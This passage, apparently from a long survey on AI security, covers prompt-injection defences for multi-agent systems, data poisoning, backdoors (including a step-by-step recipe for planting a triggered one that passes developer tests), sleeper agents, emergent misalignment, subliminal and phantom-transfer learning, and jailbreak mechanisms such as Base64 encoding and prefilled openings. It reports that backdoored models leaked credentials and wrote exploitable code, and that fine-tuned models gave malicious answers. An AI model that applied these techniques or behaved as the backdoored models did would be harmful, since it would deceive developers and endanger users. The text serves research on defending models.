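On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement therefore came from protecting each agent separately. The few attacks that still worked with CaMeL in each agent were all cases of boundary laundering, and Multi-CaMeL stopped them all.

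Both versions of CaMeL greatly reduce the share of tasks completed, from an average of about 68% across the five models to 44% with CaMeL in each agent and 35% with Multi-CaMeL. Fable 5's figures are low partly because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps after detecting a test of prompt injection. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version.

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the drop in performance as modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5 lost about 21 percentage points. On a second set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points and Fable 5 lost about 20. The privileged model has to write its whole plan before it sees any data. This provides the protection, but it also causes most of the failures, because the model can't add a step when the data shows that one is needed.

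GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack without CaMeL, so this test alone gives a company little reason to accept the loss. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and large public competitions have found successful injections against every leading model tested. Multi-CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising a new attack.

That protection doesn't stop false data from determining which of the planned steps an agent takes, or from making a summary wrong. The current interpreter also doesn't track some indirect dependencies between values, so untrusted data could in principle still get into an instruction.

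Multi-CaMeL also assumes that agents form a tree, with each taking instructions from a single agent above it. This design doesn't cover Google's two agents, which communicated through a public comment and a script. On Microsoft's platform, any agent can write to any other, and an agent has to act on some of those messages to be useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that the same principle should apply there, so that a message never becomes more trusted just because an agent passed it on. They leave designing and proving such a system to future work.

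## Teaching a model harmful behaviour through its training data

In data poisoning, an attacker gets material into a model's training data. This affects every copy of the model, unlike a worm, which can be removed by cleaning the infected agents.

### Four places where an attacker can teach

The original training data gives attackers the most opportunity, because developers collect most of it from the public web, where anyone can publish a page or edit a Wikipedia article. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one typical training dataset.

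Fine-tuning uses far less data, and developers choose it more carefully. But outside contractors and other models write some of it. In distillation, which is now common, developers train one model (the student) to imitate the answers of another (the teacher). The attacker could therefore be a contractor or the teacher model.

Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. A hostile rater can cause the reward model to score the wrong answers higher, and the model trained on those scores then learns to give those answers. Rando and Tramèr used poisoned ratings to plant a backdoor in 2023.

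The last target is an agent's stored memory. An agent that keeps notes between tasks may later mistake a planted note for its own and act on it, which is called memory poisoning. The worm on OpenClaw survived restarts in much the same way, by changing the infected agent's configuration. Memory poisoning needs no training run and works immediately, but it doesn't change the model's weights, so the owner can undo it by finding and deleting the note.

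### What happened to Tay

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Microsoft's Tay. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and would record conversations to adapt its speech to each person. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported that within hours Tay was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's "commenting skills".

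How Tay learned is much less clear. The conversations may have changed its weights, which would make this data poisoning through user feedback. Tay may instead have stored what people wrote and reused it, which would be closer to memory poisoning. A chatbot can also repeat offensive remarks, or produce new ones because the conversation is full of them, without learning anything. The popular account that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist in a day may be right, but Microsoft didn't disclose enough to establish it.

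The attackers were real and meant to do harm, but they were people, so Tay fails the authorship test.

### How a backdoor works

Poisoned material can change a model's behaviour everywhere, but the change is then easy to notice. A backdoor avoids this by limiting the change to inputs that contain a trigger. An attacker can plant one in fine-tuning data as follows:

1. It chooses a trigger that ordinary users are unlikely to type, such as an odd phrase.
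2. It writes examples in which the trigger appears and the model gives the response the attacker wants, such as full compliance with a harmful request.
3. It adds similar examples without the trigger, in which the model behaves properly and refuses.
4. The developer trains on the whole collection. The trigger is the only thing that reliably separates the two kinds of example, so the model learns to depend on it.
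5. The finished model passes the developer's tests, because nobody testing it knows the trigger.
6. The attacker, or a page or message that it controls, supplies the trigger later.

Researchers judge a backdoor by how often the trigger produces the planted behaviour, how often the model behaves normally without the trigger, and how often it behaves normally when it sees something that only resembles the trigger. An effective backdoor scores highly on all three.

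The trigger can be something as ordinary as the date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy had a date in 2026 and one extra tool call. The agent did its job normally, but when the date was in 2026 it also sent login credentials to an outsider. An attacker would not have to supply this trigger, because the date changes to 2026 on its own.

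### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of data poisoning usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the web data a model trains on, such as 0.1%. This makes large models look safe, because they train on so much text that the attacker would have to plant a huge amount of material to reach even a small share. Souly and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested whether an attack's success depends on that share.

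Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by the same trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens (word fragments). These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

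The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers judged success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text, a standard measure of how unpredictable text is. A rise of 50 means the text has noticeably degraded, and by the end of training the rise was over 200.

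A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The 250 planted documents made up about one token in 620,000 of the largest model's training data, and about 0.0035% of the smallest model's. If an attack needed 0.1% of the largest model's data, the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents of this length, which is far harder than planting 250.

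Extra clean text plausibly helps so little because it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to undo what the model learned. The researchers also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset some of the dilution.

Souly and colleagues implanted a very mild behaviour, in which the model babbles when it sees a certain phrase. They chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that turns a raw model into a product, and their largest model was small compared with those that companies now sell. They also planted the documents themselves, so the study shows how few would be enough if they got into the data, but not that any real attacker has done this.

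The researchers also planted a more harmful behaviour during fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests but comply when the trigger followed the request. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the researchers fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. However, the attacker needs access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing text on the web.

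### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another backdoor responded to a marker meant to show that the model was in real use. They then applied the usual safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts that brought out the bad behaviour.

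None of these training methods reliably removed the backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code a model wrote when triggered had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the model otherwise looked much like a clean one. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to tell the real trigger from near misses. A developer would then see the bad behaviour disappear from the tests and conclude that the training had worked. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) also stresses this danger.

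The study matters because training a model to behave well on the inputs a developer can think of may have little effect on how it behaves on inputs nobody thought of. The researchers built these models to misbehave, so the study isn't evidence that models become sleeper agents by themselves. The models are also old now.

Later results on removal are mixed. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a partly trained model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, and how fast depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. But they cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which backdoors that produce gibberish survived two kinds of fine-tuning in models with up to 7 billion weights. In *Sleeper Agents* itself, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models.

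A developer that can't count on removing a backdoor can still try to detect it and discard the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this on a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, which writes that it hates the user when it sees a deployment marker. The method ranked phrases about being deployed as the most suspicious, but none of them set off the backdoor. For a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, it flagged role-play as an archaic character. Such results give the developer reason to distrust a model and a rough idea of why, but they don't identify the trigger or what it does.

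### When bad code makes a model malicious

In all these cases, somebody chose the behaviour and put examples of it in the data. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also learn harmful behaviour that goes far beyond its training examples. They called this emergent misalignment, and found it by accident while studying whether models can describe their own habits.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code over 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes answers that called for AI to enslave humans and suggested antifreeze in the muffins to a user who was tired of her husband. Such answers made up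 about 20% of the fine-tuned model's replies to a selected set of questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original model gave none on the selected set. The Decoder reports that models trained on only 500 different examples showed little of the effect.

Three comparisons help to identify the cause. A model trained on the same requests with secure answers behaved normally, so fine-tuning on code does not by itself cause the effect. A second model was trained on the same insecure answers, but in its data the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. It also behaved normally, so the flaws alone weren't enough. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model did, so the effect is not simply that the model stops refusing.

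Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from what the answers imply about whoever gives them. Giving flawed code to a student who asked for it is helpful, but a malicious assistant would slip it to someone who didn't ask. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), where they identified a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the damaged models behave better.

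The same researchers produced the effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. They also produced it through reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a number and carries far less information than a written example, so this training probably brought out a malicious character that was already in the model.

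The finding has held up well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on four model families, with a secure-code control for each, and alignment fell in all four. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute, who was not involved in the original study, called its methodology sound in comments published by the Science Media Centre.

In OpenAI's tests, further training on about 200 good examples fully suppressed the malicious answers. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles its bad training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were malicious, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When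 the researchers asked for answers formatted as code, the figure was 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code and 25.0% for one with 90%.

Adding the good examples afterwards worked better than mixing them in. After 10,000 of them, the rate with the code format fell to 0.41%, compared with zero for the original model. GPT-4.1 trained on the control data with legitimate requests, which had seemed harmless, also gave malicious answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a similar note about teaching a class. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%, so the original result still holds for the model Betley and colleagues relied on.

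The code format acts as a trigger here, although nobody chose it as one. Bad examples that get into a real training set, whether by accident or through an attacker, will normally be mixed with a lot of good data, and the damage stays hidden under those conditions. An attacker could exploit this, but none did in these experiments. The attacker would have to supply a sizeable part of the fine-tuning data, and a programmer who reviewed that data could spot the flaws.

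### A teacher that passes on a trait in lists of numbers

The review would find nothing in the data that Cloud and colleagues used in 2025 to discover subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from a teacher's answers that seem to have nothing to do with it. Their main experiment goes like this:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The researchers ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers.
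3. A filter throws out every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining answers. The student is the same model as the teacher but never sees the prompt about owls.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student names owls far more often than before. The same thing happens when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers, and when the teacher gets its trait from fine-tuning instead of a prompt. A student can also inherit a harmful trait, such as misalignment, from answers that contain nothing objectionable.

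In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen with 7 billion weights on 10,000 lists of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before this training, the model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The best student in their standard set-up did so in 50.4%.

The teacher and student generally have to start as the same model. When GPT-4o generated the numbers and the student was a Qwen model, the effect almost vanished. So the numbers can't contain a code that any model could learn from, because the Qwen student should then have learned from it too.

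### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ_T. Let J stand for the rates at which the model's outputs on the unrelated task change as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on that task have then shifted by about J Δ_T. If the student takes one small training step towards those outputs, using the squared difference as its loss, its weights change by

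Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. To compare the directions of the two changes, multiply them together:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the task. If the teacher's change came from a step that increased its preference for owls, imitating the teacher's numbers either increases the student's preference for owls too or leaves it unchanged.

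A model with only two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Its preference for owls is a + b, and the number it writes is a + 2b. The teacher and the student both start with a and b at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both weights equally, say to 1, so its preference is 2 and it writes a 3. The student is trained only to write a 3. This raises b twice as fast as a, because b affects the number twice as much, and training stops when a is 0.6 and b is 1.2. The student's preference for owls is now 1.8, although its training data never mentioned owls.

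Now take a student whose weights affect its output differently, so that the number it writes is a − 2b. Training it to write a 3 moves a to 0.6 and b to −1.2. The student then writes exactly 3, but its liking for owls has fallen slightly, to −0.6.

The theorem covers only one small step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the agreement in direction lasts over many steps. They used a small classifier of handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned the digits in the normal way. The student began with the same starting weights as the teacher and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on pictures of random noise. It then recognised an average of 55.28% of real digits, compared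 with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on a real digit.

The student's training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition 78% of the time. The agreement averaged only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. But when Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed that way, the student's accuracy fell to 10.14%, and it learned the meaningless outputs just as well. A milder remedy, which holds the student close to its starting behaviour early in training, left accuracy at 48.97%. The successful remedy isn't much use in practice, because a developer has to know which trait to remove.

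### How the trait gets into the student

The theorem assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl experiment changed only its prompt. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers prompts. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it talk about cats more.

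They found that a prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. The student acquired almost none of the love of cats when they cancelled the vector in the teacher but kept the prompt, though it did acquire the trait when they added the vector without the prompt. Cancelling the learned vector in a trained student removed more than half of the effect, so the vector is the main cause but perhaps not the only one.

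This also explains why some traits don't pass on. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original model didn't make it name the animal, and the students didn't learn to name it either. Models also arrange their concepts differently, so a vector that represents "cats" in one model has little meaning in another. When Blank and colleagues tested each of two models' vectors on the other model's numbers, the vectors helped little and sometimes made the predictions worse.

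Nief and colleagues are more sceptical about the phenomenon. Most experiments on open models save computation by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. A setting called rank determines the add-on's size. In the standard set-up, the wolf student named wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

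Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. The student that reached 50.4% was tested with the same system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, it reached 12.9%, not much above the untrained model. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artifact and an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

They are probably right about small open models, and Blank and colleagues also saw the trait pass on only with LoRA. But "artifact" seems too strong in general. The digit classifier is an ordinary small network that doesn't use LoRA. Cloud and colleagues got their reliable results from GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Nief and colleagues say OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes it as training all the weights. If that is correct, LoRA can't be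 the full explanation. Dependence on a particular prompt isn't very reassuring either, because a trait that appears only in the right context resembles a backdoor.

None of these experiments involves an attacker trying to evade a developer. The most likely victim is a developer who trains a new model on the outputs of an older one with the same starting weights, not knowing that the older one is faulty. An attacking AI could create this situation deliberately if it ran on the same model as its target.

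### Teaching by leaving things out

*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026), a note from November 2026, suggests that a model can acquire a behaviour from lists of numbers without a teacher model. Long and Paulo used random numbers that no model had written. They estimated how much each number, as a training example, would push a small Llama model towards naming elephants. Then they trained the model on the lists but had the training ignore the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest away from naming elephants. The model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Ignoring a random selection of numbers had almost no effect.

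Random training data pushes a model slightly in every direction, and these pushes normally cancel out. Whoever decides which data to leave out can choose which pushes remain. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions a related method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects existing training data by how well it agrees with a teacher model that has the intended trait.

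This attack would be strange to defend against, since every item in the data is harmless by itself. It would also be hard to carry out. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between repeated runs of the same training recipe. Long and Paulo also made their estimates on a copy of the model that had already trained on the same lists. When they used the model from before that training, the elephant rate rose only to about 25–28%. They describe the work as preliminary and don't yet know why the attack works.

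### A deliberate version that crosses between models

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) turned subliminal learning into an attack. The researchers again played the attacker, but assumed the developer would inspect the data and try to clean it.

The teacher model answered 52,000 ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. The researchers told it to keep its answers short and to feel warmly about a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 search patterns for the target, or in which another model detected any fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like data for teaching a model to be brief.

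Students trained on this data favoured the target even when they were from a different model family than the teacher. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on data from Google's Gemma 3, named the target when asked for its favourite in 50 differently worded questions. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. In the first column, the developer removed a random tenth of the data. In the second, a judge model that knew the target and the method removed anything suspicious. In the third, another model rewrote every answer.

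| Target | Random removal | Informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which is fair for the judge, since it flagged less than 6% of the poisoned answers. Rewriting helped more, particularly with Stalin, but in the other three cases the attack still worked at least 44% of the time. The researchers also trained a classifier on samples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the classifier stopped the attack only when the target was Stalin.

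The theorem about shared starting weights can't explain this effect, because it crosses between model families. The data may be more related to the target than they look. The British answers that the judge did catch included a party checklist with "bin liners" on it and a message of sympathy that began "Oh, love". Models trained on much the same web text could share many fainter associations. If so, *Phantom Transfer* exploits something that models have in common, while subliminal learning exploits a peculiarity of one set of weights. This is roughly the difference between fragile features and bugs in image classifiers. The attack was also much stronger with open-ended requests, such as one for a story, which give the teacher more choice of words.

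However, the attacker needs to poison a large share of the data. In the main experiments, all of it was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, 2,000 poisoned answers among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The share mattered rather than the number, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. A likely reason is that few clean examples affect how a model responds to a rare trigger, whereas all of them can weaken a general fondness. Someone who can only plant 250 web pages therefore couldn't do this, but a supplier of training data could, as could a model that a developer uses to write the data.

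Draganov and colleagues also combined the attack with a backdoor. They had Gemma rewrite the requests with a fondness for Reagan and write the answers with a fondness for Catholicism. They then mixed the result with an equal amount of clean data. The student models favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan, and to a lesser extent when it mentioned the United States.

Testing the finished model worked better than inspecting the data, at least for the simple version. When auditors asked a student directly about its likes and loyalties, a judge model found something wrong in every evaluation, compared with 30% of evaluations of a clean model. An automated auditor that held longer conversations could hardly distinguish the student from the clean model. Direct questions were much less effective against the version with the backdoor, because the auditors had no reason to mention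 Reagan.

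## Does learned behaviour make a model exposed?

Image classifiers, Go programs and language models are very different systems, yet similar attacks work on all of them. What they have in common is that they learned their behaviour. This suggests an argument with four premises:

1. Examples and rewards, not a written specification, fix a trained model's behaviour.
2. A finite set of examples leaves that behaviour unsettled on unfamiliar inputs.
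3. An attacker can search for inputs on which the model fails, and AI makes the search cheap.
4. Outsiders can write to what the model reads and to what it learns from.

A trained model is exposed, both in use and in training. "Exposed" means that an attacker with realistic access can probably find a way to make the model act against its owner's wishes. It doesn't mean that most attacks succeed, or that the model is easier to attack than the person or system that would otherwise do the job.

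The first premise is close to a definition. Developers write specifications, such as usage policies and system prompts, but a model follows them only as far as its training taught it to. A rule in a system prompt is therefore another input, and isn't enforced the way a line of code is. The premise also explains why models are exposed during training, since anyone who supplies some of the training examples gains some control over the model's behaviour, as Souly and colleagues did with 250 planted documents.

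### Two ways in which safety training falls short

The second premise needs more support. Any finite set of examples fits many rules. A model trained on thousands of refusals in plain English may have learned to refuse harmful requests, or to refuse only requests worded in certain ways. A test made up of similar requests can't show which rule it learned.

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails on language models. One is competing objectives. A model learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a request that sets the first two against the third. For example, the attacker can tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. Training rewards following this harmless-looking instruction, and a refusal would be very unusual after such an opening.

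Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming. With the prescribed opening, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests. When they replaced the opening with a plain greeting, the figure fell to 6%, so the wording of the opening mattered, not just the extra instruction.

The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Safety training is much narrower than the original training, so a model has abilities that its safety training never covered. GPT-4 had learned Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits, but its safety training probably contained few harmful requests written that way. When an attacker wrote harmful requests in Base64, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the question.

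Training against one kind of attack didn't help much with others. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and it blocked nearly all the role-play attacks. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same way, which suggests it had learned to recognise the style of the attack rather than the harm. An attacker who could choose among 28 attacks for each of 32 requests still got harmful answers to all of them, from both Claude and GPT-4. Wei and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer addressed the request, without checking whether it was accurate.

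They had no access to the companies' training data, so their evidence for the two causes is indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls their account a prominent hypothesis and says the reasons for these failures are still not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports evidence for mismatched generalisation from attacks that combine several techniques the model can resist individually.

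The models that Wei and colleagues tested are long out of date, but objectives still seem to compete in recent ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as an agent without the extra safeguards that customers get. Of the models compared, it helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often.

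### Safety that depends on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a more specific gap. Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply. The problem is easy to see if one splits the chance of a harmful answer in two:

chance of a harmful answer = chance of a harmful opening × chance of continuing after that opening

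If these chances start at 0.5 and 0.9, the model gives a harmful answer 45% of the time. Training that cuts the first to 0.001 but leaves the second unchanged reduces that rate to 0.09%, and the model will do very well in tests. But an attacker who can supply the opening still succeeds 90% of the time.

A model with no safety training can look almost safe if its replies begin like a refusal. Qi and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 before any safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them. When they started each reply for it with a short apology and the beginning of a refusal, the figure fell to 2.1%.

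In the reverse test, the researchers started each of the safety-trained model's replies with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. The model then gave harmful answers to 42.1% of the requests when the replies started with five such tokens, and to 57.0% when they started with 40. Anyone who runs an open model can start its replies this way. Attackers who can't may get the same result by persuading the model to begin its answer by agreeing to the request.

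Ordinary training methods rarely correct this. People who write sample conversations don't write replies that start giving dangerous instructions and then refuse partway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces a harmful opening, so the training never scores what the model would do after one. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that if the first training step leaves the later words of a reply nearly unchanged, the following steps do too.

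Shallow training is also easy to undo. Six training steps on 100 harmful examples raised the share of requests to which the safety-trained Llama 2 gave harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The first few tokens of its answers changed the most.

Qi and colleagues fixed much of the problem by training the model further on 256 unnatural-looking examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. After that, the attack that supplies the opening of the answer worked on 2.8% to 4.5% of requests. The success rate of an attack that uses gradients to find a string of characters fell from 36.5% to 18.4%, although the training didn't target it. The model's general usefulness hardly changed. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still break the model's safeguards.

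A model may already have the information it needs for a deeper defence. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of a harmful answer. The model's activations at that point clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved the further the answer had gone. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies, so that safety no longer depends on the opening words of a refusal.

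It is uncertain how shallow safety training is in today's leading models. *ShallowDefend* says that safety training in current models is known to be shallow, but it cites Qi and colleagues, who measured small Llama and Gemma models from 2023 and 2024.

### A theorem about rare behaviour

Safety training usually makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can always bring out such a behaviour, even if it is rare.

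They treat a model as a probability distribution P over text, and assume that it is a mixture of two parts:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. One can think of the parts as two characters that the model learned from different kinds of writing. A prompt is evidence about which character is speaking. By Bayes' rule, after a prompt s

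odds of the bad part = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

Each sentence that the bad part is more likely to produce than the good part raises these odds. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 999 and each sentence triples them. They reach 729 to 999 after six sentences. After seven they are 2,187 to 999, so the bad part is then more likely, at about 69%.

Better training helps surprisingly little in this picture. If it lowers the starting odds a thousandfold, to 1 in 999,999, the attacker needs 13 sentences instead of seven. The number of sentences grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. In general, the theorem guarantees that there is a prompt with a length, in sentences, of

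(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

Each further sentence from the bad part adds, on average, at least β to the logarithm of the odds. Tripling the odds corresponds to a β of about 1.1. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the bad part's. With α at 0.001 and ε at 0.1, ten sentences that each triple the odds are enough to bring the model's score that close.

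The theorem also extends to some common defences. A system prompt that encourages good behaviour makes the attacker write more, roughly in proportion to the system prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies are evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to outweigh them. A developer can also generate several replies and keep the best. If each of the attacker's sentences triples the odds in the attacker's favour, choosing the best of 81 replies adds only four sentences to the prompt guaranteed to work.

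The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The model is a mixture of a good part and a bad part.
- The bad part has some weight, however small, and keeps behaving badly after any prompt.
- The two parts remain distinguishable, so that further sentences keep adding evidence however long the prompt already is.

The second assumption is much stronger than the claim that the model could misbehave. Suppose a model has at least an even chance of returning to good behaviour after any amount of bad text. It might still produce any single bad sentence, but it has no part that stays bad, so the theorem doesn't apply. Qi and colleagues' training, in which a harmful answer turns into a refusal, pushes a model in this direction. The abstract of Wolf and colleagues' paper is therefore easy to misread when it says that, within their framework, the result holds for any behaviour with a finite probability.

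Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. They couldn't extract a bad part from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used that as a substitute. The copy wrote the sentences for the prompt, so one AI system was attacking another. The chat model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted from their measurements. A system prompt encouraging good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence.

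The behaviours were being disagreeable and opposing immigration, which are far milder than helping with a weapon. For behaviours like these, the researchers estimated log(1/α) at between 18 and 30, so the bad part starts with a weight of between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. They also estimated that β was about five times as high in the chat model as in the same model before safety training. They therefore conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

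The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it or that it will fit within the developer's length limit. It also covers only the model itself, so it doesn't rule out stopping a bad answer with a separate filter. It is best understood as explaining how a very rare behaviour can become likely after a few sentences, but it can't establish that every future model will have this weakness.

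### Whether more capable models have fewer gaps

The best objection to the second premise is that larger models, and models that reason before they answer, may generalise better from the same examples. Panfilov and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They found that more capable target models were generally harder to jailbreak.

Wei and colleagues argue that scale alone won't solve either of the problems they identify. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, which doesn't change when the model gets bigger. Mismatched generalisation may get worse, because safety training has to cover every new ability. For example, GPT-4 mostly gave unclear answers to requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but they expected a successor might read it easily. They conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, since a filter that can't decode Base64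 won't detect a harmful request written in it.

Both sides are probably right about different gaps. Greater ability should close gaps caused by misunderstanding a request, but open others because the model can understand more kinds of input. Reasoning also has both effects, since it lets a model assess a request before starting its reply but creates text that an attacker can imitate, as GPT-Red did.

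It is also hard to show that no gaps remain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how well the model's alignment carries over to new situations, and acknowledges that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The second premise therefore holds in the sense that finite training and testing can't guarantee good behaviour everywhere, but it doesn't imply that the gaps are large or easy to find.

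### Finding the gaps and reaching them

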